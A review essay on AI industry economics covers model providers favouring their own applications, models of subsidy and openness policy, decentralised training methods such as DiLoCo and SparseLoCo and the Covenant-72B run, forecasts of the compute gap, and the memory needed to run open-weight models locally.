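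application quality = *α* × service quality + (1 − *α*) × developer's own effort

If the provider makes a rival's service slightly worse, it spends less on infrastructure and some of the rival's users move to its own application. But the rival may shut down or switch providers, and the provider then loses its access fee. Suppose slower service moves 300 users to the provider's application, which earns $20 a month from each, or $6,000 a month in total. If the rival pays $40,000 a month and the slowdown raises its chance of leaving by 10 percentage points, the provider's expected loss is $4,000 a month, so the slowdown is profitable. If the rival can switch easily and its chance of leaving rises by 30 points, the expected loss is $12,000 a month and the slowdown is unprofitable.

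In Besanson's equations, the provider gives its own application better service than its rivals get when:

*α* × *m* × *S* × [(1 − *S*) + *s*] > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*

On the left, *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own application, *S* is that application's share of users and *s* is each rival's share. On the right, *p* is the access fee, *ρ* is the probability that a rival enters, *η* measures how strongly entry responds to service quality, and *q* is the quality rivals receive. Favouritism therefore grows with the provider's own margin and shrinks as access fees rise or rivals find it easier to leave.

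The inequality reflects more than sabotage, because the term (1 − *S*) comes from the provider's ordinary incentive to improve its own product. A gap in service can therefore open even if the provider gains nothing from holding rivals back. Besanson also assumes that each rival pays a flat fee however many users it has. Real providers mostly charge by use, so a provider that drives users away from a rival loses income immediately, which weakens its incentive to give rivals worse service.

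Besanson applies the model to four companies and puts the gap at 0.27 for Google, the largest of the four, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That number doesn't follow from the published inputs. With *α* at 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and 20 rivals, the left side of the inequality can't exceed 0.084 whatever Google's market share, and the gap has to be smaller than that. Solving the equations in full with those inputs gives the rivals better service than Google's own application. The model is useful for predicting the direction of each effect, but its numbers and its ranking of companies deserve little weight. So does its estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95 billion a year, which is based on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

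The model's predictions are more valuable, because outsiders can check them:

- Providers with more products of their own give those products a larger advantage over rivals in speed and reliability.
- Assistants that choose tools for users favour the provider's own tools more when outsiders can't observe the choice.
- Gaps in service widen after customers have become dependent.
- Users lose most in products that rely heavily on the AI model, such as coding tools.
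- When a provider reserves its strongest model for selected partners, customers fall into two distinct groups by capability.
- Those gaps in capability last longer than gaps in speed or reliability.

An auditor could test the first prediction by sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its public interface, at the same times of day, for several months. As of April 2026, nobody had published systematic measurements of this kind. The results would need careful interpretation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved compute to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that outsiders could not distinguish such a move from an ordinary shortage of capacity.

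Restricting access to models raises a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Besanson shows that a provider can profit from withholding its best model, but accepts that withholding a dangerous model may still be better for society. Anthropic's partners included Google and Microsoft, so the restriction is unlikely to have been a plan to weaken competitors.

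The same reasoning applies to data centres. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also depends on its rent, and under the model this dependence gives Anthropic some protection.

### What a second supplier changes

Besanson defends assuming a single provider by arguing that many business customers have built their products around one model and can't easily switch. He acknowledges that the foreclosure incentive is weaker when customers use software that sends requests to whichever model they choose.

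An extension of his model gives a way to measure how much this matters. The provider starts by treating everybody equally, then makes the service worse once its customers have invested in it, but only up to the point where a customer would be better off leaving. If an equally good alternative exists and switching would cost a customer $1 million, the provider can impose up to $1 million of harm before the customer leaves. Competition between suppliers therefore limits the harm to the cost of switching. When every supplier is short of chips, the alternative is worse or unavailable, and even a supplier with a modest market share can behave more like the single provider in the model.

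Having several suppliers may also help less if they all compete with their customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each sell their own coding tools, so a coding-tool startup that switches between them is still buying from a competitor. Besanson leaves open whether such suppliers would compete by offering good service or would all favour their own products.

### Subsidies and price competition

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, also assume one provider, but ask which government policies help consumers. Two firms adapt the provider's AI model with their own specialist data (fine-tuning) and sell competing products. Their example is legal assistants, which Harvey and Thomson Reuters both built on OpenAI's models. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for running the finished model. Each firm then chooses how much data to use, which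 determines its product's quality, and sets a price. The provider's computing costs and the firms' data-cleaning costs both rise with the square of the amount of data.

A policy that sharpens price competition, for instance by making prices easier to compare, helps consumers by lowering the prices firms charge. But each extra customer then brings in less profit, so firms have less reason to spend on quality. The provider partly offsets this by cutting its fine-tuning price. Consumers have a lot of quality to lose when computing and data are cheap, because firms then do a lot of fine-tuning. If computing and data are expensive, firms do little fine-tuning anyway, and the lower prices matter more.

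For illustration, the model's equations give the following results when price competition rises from 0 to 1 on the model's scale. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

| | Low costs | High costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.23 → 1.01 | 0.83 → 0.74 |
| Quality added by fine-tuning | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

(The low-cost case sets the cost coefficients at 0.24 for the provider's computing and 0.26 for the firms' data. The high-cost case sets them at 1 and 0.5. Both leave out competition on quality.)

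Compute subsidies work the other way round. In the model, the government pays part of the provider's computing cost, the provider cuts its fine-tuning price, and firms use more data. Consumers always gain something, but the gain exceeds the public expense only when costs are relatively low, because then a small price cut brings forth a lot of extra fine-tuning. With the low costs in the table and no price competition, a small subsidy gives consumers about 1.46 for every 1 that the government spends. With the high costs, it gives them 0.67. Very generous subsidies lose money even when costs are low, because firms end up doing too much fine-tuning. (Two passages of policy advice in the paper reverse these conditions, but its equations support the version given here.)

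Qian and colleagues conclude that as compute gets cheaper, subsidies will become more useful and price competition less useful. But they give no dollar values for the thresholds at which this changes, so a government can't tell which side of them it is on. Every subsidy in the model raises the provider's profit, which is a problem if the goal is to weaken the largest companies. A third policy, helping customers compare quality, always benefits consumers in the model, but it also raises the provider's profit and lowers the profits of the firms that depend on it. The model fixes the number of those firms at two, so it can't show whether cheaper compute would bring in new ones.

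*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second supplier, which changes some of the results. An established developer sells its AI model to a company that builds an application, such as Cursor with its coding tool, and a rival developer appears later. The established developer chooses its fee and how open to be, from documentation to downloadable weights. Openness makes its AI model easier to adapt, but also makes it easier for the customer to adopt the rival's. The experience the customer gains with the first model gives it a reason to stay.

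If experience matters little, the established developer charges a high fee, opens up fully and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but withholds information that would help the customer switch. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to increase usage and can be more open again. Real companies revise these choices. Meta offered its Llama models for download through 2025, then released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

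A law that requires full openness can therefore backfire, because it may make the rival so attractive that the established developer stops trying to keep the customer and raises its fee. The customer then does less to adapt the model at first, and this early loss can exceed the later benefit of easier switching. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models, which suggests that making know-how and tools portable would make an openness rule safer.

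Merging the developer with its customer removes the fee between them, but it commits the merged company to its own AI model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises profits and benefits consumers when experience matters a lot, but can harm both when experience matters little.

Subsidies look riskier here than in the single-supplier model. If the government pays part of the customer's fee, the established developer may give up its low-fee strategy. Xu and colleagues find that the fee can rise by more than the subsidy, and that this can leave society worse off even before counting the public money spent. For example, if the fee is $5 and a $1 subsidy leads the developer to raise it to $7, the customer pays $6, more than before. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits both developers, the customer and consumers. These results may differ from those of Qian and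 colleagues partly because their subsidy lowers the provider's costs, while this one lowers the customer's bill.

Neither economic model distinguishes AI developers from data centre owners. Many leading developers rent computing capacity, so the owners would also respond to a subsidy for developers. If the supply of chips can't grow quickly, subsidised developers would bid against one another for the same machines, and much of the public money would go to the owners as higher rent.

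## Experiments in training one model on many owners' machines

If thousands of people could pool their machines to train a model, no single company would have to pay for the whole run, as economic models of AI usually assume. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, pointed out that a hundred thousand desktop PCs at $2,500 each would have far more raw computing power than the $250 million cluster that trained GPT-3, for the same price. But ordinary training methods couldn't use that power efficiently, because PCs on the internet exchange data too slowly. Small projects still succeeded, including one described in Hugging Face's *Deep Learning over the Internet*, in which 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model that came close to the best results for that language. Since then, models trained this way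 have become much larger, mainly because engineers have found ways to exchange less data.

### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

When several machines train one model, each usually holds a full copy and works on a different part of each batch of text. Each machine computes a gradient, a list of proposed changes with one number for every parameter. After each batch, the machines average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy, because the copies would otherwise diverge.

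Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would involve over home internet connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Training it took about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, sending one gradient out and getting the average back takes:

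2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

At 8 days each, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, not counting computation. A group willing to spend ten minutes on each exchange could train a model of about 600 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

### Exchanging updates less often

One solution is to let the machines work alone for longer. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. A round of DiLoCo goes like this:

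1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of ordinary updates (inner steps), without contacting anyone.
3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is called a pseudo-gradient, because the next step uses it like a gradient.
4. The participants average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared model. This is the outer step, and the next round starts from the updated model.

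If *w* is the shared model at the start of a round and *v* is one participant's copy at the end of its inner steps, then:

pseudo-gradient *d* = *w* − *v*

new *w* = old *w* − *α* × (average of all the *d*)

The number *α* sets the size of the outer step. When *α* is 1, the new shared model is the average of everybody's copies.

Douillard and colleagues found that participants could take up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of quality. That cuts the communication time in the DeepSeek example from 5,000 years to 10. Participants can also round the numbers they send (quantisation). Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the time further, to two and a half years. That is still too slow, but a smaller model or a faster connection would make training practical.

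### Sending less each time

SparseLoCo, the method behind the largest run so far, keeps DiLoCo's rounds but sends only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it works. Each participant divides its pseudo-gradient into chunks of 4,096 numbers, picks the 64 largest in each chunk (ignoring signs) and rounds each of those to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. It must also say where in the chunk each number belongs. There are 4,096 possible positions, and 2^12 = 4,096, so a position takes 12 bits. The saving is:

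(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

Throwing away 63 of every 64 numbers would ruin the training if they were lost for good. Each participant therefore keeps a running record, *e*, of what it hasn't sent, and adds it to the next round's pseudo-gradient. This is called error feedback:

*b* = *β* × *e* + *d*

*s* = the 64 largest numbers in each chunk of *b*, rounded

new *e* = *b* − *s*

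The participant sends *s*, and the outer step averages everybody's *s* instead of *d*. The constant *β*, which was 0.95 in the Covenant run, makes old leftovers fade slowly. Suppose one parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.10 every round, and only numbers above 0.25 reach the top 64. The accumulated value is 0.10 in the first round, 0.195 in the second and 0.285 in the third, when the participant sends it. Small but consistent changes are therefore sent late, and random ones tend to cancel out.

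The Covenant run took 30 inner steps per round, so each participant uploaded 30 × 146 ≈ 4,400 times less data than it would have with a full 32-bit gradient at every step. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers, reduced uploads by a factor of 400.

SparseLoCo scales poorly because each participant downloads every other participant's update. For a model of 72 billion parameters, one update is about 2 gigabytes, so each of 20 participants downloads about 38 gigabytes per round. With a thousand participants, each would download about 2 terabytes.

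### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every participant to hold the whole model, so home computers can't be used to train large models with them. In model parallelism, each machine holds only some of the model's layers. The machine with the first layers processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers, and so on to the last layer. Corrections then pass through the machines in reverse order.

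These transfers happen for every piece of text, so the machines can't save them up as they can in DiLoCo. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* gives an example from Pluralis, a startup that specialises in this approach. In a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers, the activations for one passage of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) take up 67 megabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If every layer is on a different machine, one pass through the model takes about 3 minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands of passes.

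Pluralis constrains the layers so that their outputs follow a simple shared pattern. The sender can then describe an output with about a hundredth as many numbers, and the receiver can reconstruct it exactly. Each transfer takes about 0.05 seconds. With larger models, machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the machines exchange but quadruples the computation.

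Pluralis tested the system in 2025 with 303 participants and more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. Many had connections slower than 100 megabits per second, and machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only 10% of the other machines holding the same layers. Pluralis let training continue even when copies of the same layers differed slightly. After every fifth update, machines holding the same layers averaged a small part of their parameters to limit these differences.

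The model learned about as well as one that Pluralis trained centrally for comparison. But it saw only 36 billion tokens in more than three weeks. A standard rule of thumb for training compute is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, the run used about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of INTELLECT-1's total.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* takes model splitting further by letting each worker train its block of layers without waiting for the others. In ordinary model parallelism, the first layers can't learn until the last layers have finished and sent back their corrections. BlockTrain instead gives each block its own task, which is to recover the right answer from a version with random noise added. Different blocks learn to handle different amounts of noise, and the finished model runs them in sequence. In a small test with text from Wikipedia,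 the method, running on one GPU, had an error of 1.36, against about 1.32 for a model of the same kind trained in the ordinary way. A run over the public internet had a higher error, 1.81. In simulations of unreliable networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived on time. These models are far too small to show whether the method would work for a useful chatbot.

### The largest runs

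Lidin and colleagues tested three models trained over the internet and two models of similar size that companies or research groups had trained in ordinary data centres. The scores below are for MMLU, a test of school and university subjects with four choices per question, so random guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | MMLU |
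|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (internet) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (internet) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (internet) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 (data centre) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

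Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 at up to 14 sites with eight H100 chips each. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with a method that sends large changes immediately and holds small ones back until they add up. Both projects let only approved participants join. Lidin and colleagues found that Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, but they tested a checkpoint from its first run and describe the project as still in progress.

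Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when its developer, Covenant AI, published the results in March 2026. Anyone could take part if they had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight would cost about $330,000, based on the $3 million price Epoch AI has used for a rack of 72 comparable chips. Participants could also rent the chips, but if they rented from cloud companies, the run would have used the same data centres as everyone else. Lidin and colleagues don't report who owned the machines.

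At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round and a maximum of 20. The total is based on registered identities. Lidin and colleagues call it a minimum because identities can change hands, but it could also be too high if some owners registered several machines separately.

Each round lasted about 20 minutes, followed by 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. The paper reports connection speeds of no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, speeds that some homes have. But at those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte update would take more than two minutes, and downloading 19 others would take about ten. Finishing in 70 seconds would require connections about ten times faster. That is plausible for servers of this kind, but it makes the run weaker evidence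 about what household connections can do.

### How good is Covenant-72B?

Covenant-72B narrowly beat both data-centre models on MMLU. It scored lower than both on four other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage (80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2). After further training as a chatbot, it scored 63.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while K2's chat version scored 79.0%.

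Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". The models differ in the content and amount of their training text and in many details of the method. They attribute the weaker scores mainly to differences in data and training recipes, but better data could equally explain the stronger ones. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about filtering web text. Measuring how much quality is lost by training over the internet would require training the same model on the same text in one data centre. Covenant's developers report favourable comparisons of this kind, but only at small scale.

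The baselines are also old. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like this in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned in 2026. He notes that the run used about 160 chips at a time, while frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands. He thinks such models may end up mostly on people's own devices, while proprietary models trained with far more compute run in the cloud.

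Covenant AI opened the run to strangers, so it needed a way to check their work. It used a program called a validator, which applied each participant's update to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved on a small sample of text. The validator also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text had probably copied someone else's work, and got a negative score. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the validator accepted 17.

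The participants supplied the hardware, but Covenant AI ran the project. It chose the model's design and training text, and lengthened the schedule when fewer participants joined than it had planned. The updates passed through storage rented from Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the validator ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network with which Covenant AI later had a dispute. Anyone can download and use the finished model under a permissive licence, so access to the model is much more widely shared than control over its training was.

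Some newer projects have barely started. In December 2026, CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* offered volunteers a model with about 657 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's size. The new model's parameters were still random because the volunteers were supposed to train it.

### Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. A machine that produces them needs a recent copy of the model, but it doesn't have to exchange gradients with other machines. Its copy can be a few updates out of date, so it can keep working while it downloads the next one.

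For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines produce attempts at problems, and a smaller group used those attempts to update the model. Prime Intellect discarded sets of attempts that had all scored the same, because they gave the model nothing to learn from. Each update therefore required more attempts, and the machines producing them did four times as much computing as the machines doing the training. As a result, about 80% of the computing was work that is easy to spread across many machines.

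INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that the large Chinese company Alibaba had trained. The participants improved that model, so they depended on Alibaba's decision to release it. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. If more of the progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, decentralised projects can contribute to a larger part of it, as long as somebody keeps releasing good models to start from.

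### One owner with several sites

A company that owns all its data centres can avoid most of these difficulties by buying better connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre-optic cable would join the sites and carry 6 petabits per second between neighbours, a hundred million times the speed of the home connection in the DeepSeek example. The article calls this "decentralized" training, but by the definitions of Kryś and colleagues it is distributed training.

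With such a network, the sites could exchange full gradients after every batch, as in ordinary training. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the exchanges would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centres and another $150 billion or so for the computers.

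Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The AI company Core Automation also did a two-site run in November 2026. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, and to link several sites when they can't.

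### How much computing power could volunteers gather?

Bandwidth may not limit decentralised training for long. Epoch AI calculated what INTELLECT-1 could have done with newer techniques over the same connections. Sending fewer numbers, with fewer bits in each, would have allowed a model 8 times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so the total computation would grow by 8 × 8 = 64 times. Communicating while the chips were still computing would allow the model to double in size again, which multiplies the computation by 4. The total would be 256 times INTELLECT-1's, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody has combined all these techniques at that scale, and each one somewhat reduces the model's quality.

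The harder problem is finding enough machines. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown by about 5 times a year. At those rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 every year, so the time to close it is:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(4)

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at a factor of about 1,000, which would take 5.0 years to close. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would fit a factor of about 2,000. Either way, decentralised runs would not catch up until around 2031.

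That calculation assumes that compute is equally useful in both settings. But DiLoCo gets less efficient as more participants join, because each one's copy drifts in a slightly different direction. Going from one participant to eight costs about as much quality as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for *n* participants is:

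penalty = 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

By this formula, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same model. Making up the difference would take another 1.3 years. No one has tested the formula with anywhere near 10,000 participants, and methods such as SparseLoCo may behave differently.

The other assumption is that growth of 20 times a year can continue. Epoch AI looked for past projects that might show how large a network of independent machines can get. The largest volunteer project, Folding@home, simulated the movements of proteins for medical research and reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak in 2020. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but not a frontier model of 2025. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts Folding@home's peak at half that speed, 1.2 ×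 10^18 operations per second.

Bitcoin shows how much people will invest in equipment when a network pays them. Epoch AI estimates that Bitcoin miners' equipment and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long, the founder of Pluralis, instead used Bitcoin's electricity consumption, which he put at 17 gigawatts, about 70 times what Meta's planned purchase of 350,000 H100 chips would have drawn in 2024. The estimate based on money is the better guide, because AI chips cost much more per watt than mining machines. Mining machines can't train AI models, so the comparison only indicates how much people might invest in a training network.

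From these two examples, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size at the end of 2025, and that the current growth could therefore last 3 to 6 years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. At the current rate of 20 times a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and 5,000 in 2.8 years. If frontier runs kept growing by 5 times a year, the growth of decentralised runs would run out about two years before they caught up, even in the Bitcoin case. Frontier runs would then still be about 19 times as large.

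Growth also seems to have slowed. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the compute used in the largest run grew about 8-fold in 15 or 16 months, or roughly 5-fold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at that rate the gap would not shrink. The early growth started from projects like the Bengali one, and a run with 40 volunteers is much easier to scale up 20-fold than one that already needs $330,000 worth of chips from every participant.

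The comparison with data centres is even less favourable. Epoch AI put the speed of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7 × 10^16, which would make Templar more than 4,000 times slower than Fairwater. Epoch AI may have got the exponent wrong, since its estimates of how far such networks could grow fit a speed of 9 × 10^16. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

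### How far away is the frontier?

Epoch AI measured the gap against xAI's Grok 4, which it estimated took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Frontier developers rarely publish such numbers, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital reported. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

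This makes the gap look much smaller. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took about 210 times as much. At Epoch AI's growth rates, decentralised runs would close that gap in 3.9 years instead of 5. If frontier runs stopped growing, decentralised runs would close it in 1.8 years.

The disclosure covers most Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it, and used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5. At that figure, the gap would be about 630 and the catch-up time 4.7 years.

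But a smaller gap in compute doesn't mean a smaller gap in ability. Kaplan and McCandlish attribute much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Claude models trained with at most a few hundred times Covenant-72B's compute are at the frontier in 2026, while Covenant-72B is about as good as a model from 2023. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2, so its developers had gained some efficiency since then, but far less than Anthropic had.

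Decentralised projects can use any published algorithm, but developers have commercial reasons to keep their best ones secret. Anthropic can read how SparseLoCo works, for example, without revealing to Covenant AI how it trains Claude. If better algorithms matter more than additional chips, pooling chips addresses less of the frontier developers' advantage.

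## Running open-weight models on hardware the user owns

Once a developer has trained a model and released its weights, other people can copy it by downloading a file. Ten thousand people can each run a copy without their machines communicating, because the weights no longer change and one person's answer doesn't depend on anyone else's.

Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter during training: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter and 8 for the optimiser's running records. Wojdyla's project, Marin, trained a model with 535 billion parameters in 2026. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model needs about 8.6 terabytes, which would fill 44 of Nvidia's B200 chips before any computation started. Running it with its parameters rounded to about 4 bits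 takes 290 gigabytes, which fits on two B200s.

### How much memory a model needs

The basic calculation is:

memory for the weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. People who run models at home usually round them to about 4 bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for these rounded weights, slightly more than the 0.5 bytes that exactly 4 bits would take.

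| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 15 GB |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 1,070 GB | 290 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,510 GB |

A computer also needs room for a cache, where the model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation so far. For a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI allows 7 gigabytes for the cache and 2 for other software. With these included, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 24 gigabytes, the capacity of a high-end gaming card. But models that reason at length can write 20,000 tokens before they finish an answer. At that length, the cache grows to 16 gigabytes, and the total no longer fits even on a 32-gigabyte card.

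Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can run on a home computer. The programmer Simon Willison reported on Hacker News that he had run a 16.8-gigabyte version, which works out to 5 bits per parameter, on a Mac laptop chip. It used about 20 gigabytes of memory and produced 25 tokens per second, faster than most people read.

Kimi K3 is too large for a single home machine. SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-weight model, and the investor Tunguz gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it would fill 63 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter for people who run AI at home, puts the limit for one home machine at 128 gigabytes and describes users who link several together. Kimi K3 would need twelve such machines. It would just fit on a server with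 eight B200 chips, the minimum equipment for joining the Covenant-72B training run, with about 5% of the memory left for the cache. The chips cost roughly $330,000, so a university or a hospital could own such a server, but few households could.

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Marin model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, since the next token may need different parameters. For home users, memory is therefore often a bigger obstacle than computation.

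### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight and closed models for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model was four months behind on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The four-month figure counts near-ties in favor of open-weight models. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

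When closed models are improving quickly, an open-weight model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Both scored about 51 on the index the article used, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The lag may be longer in practice. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that developers of closed models don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results on particular skills, which show lags of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*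 (2026) argues that closed models are more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, particularly for people who keep giving them new kinds of work.

Still, the open-weight models of 2026 are useful for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. It also says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

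Those comparisons use the best open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on one gaming graphics card lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months on a leaderboard where people vote for the better answer. For example, LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old, and closed models have improved a lot since.

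### Who uses open-weight models, and where they run

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026 and American developers for 33%, according to Akimitsu, who cautions that one platform doesn't cover all use. A caption in the same paper attributes the 66% to Chinese developers in general. Some of their models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, cannot be downloaded, so the open-weight share may be lower.

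OpenRouter's rankings also measure tokens rather than spending. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that tokens from the premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much as others. If every American token cost 10 times as much as a Chinese one, Chinese models' 66% share of tokens would account for 17% of spending, or 6% if American tokens cost 30 times as much. Free offers distort the count further. Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, reports that free access to a Tencent model and an Nvidia model pushed up weekly token volume by about 150%.

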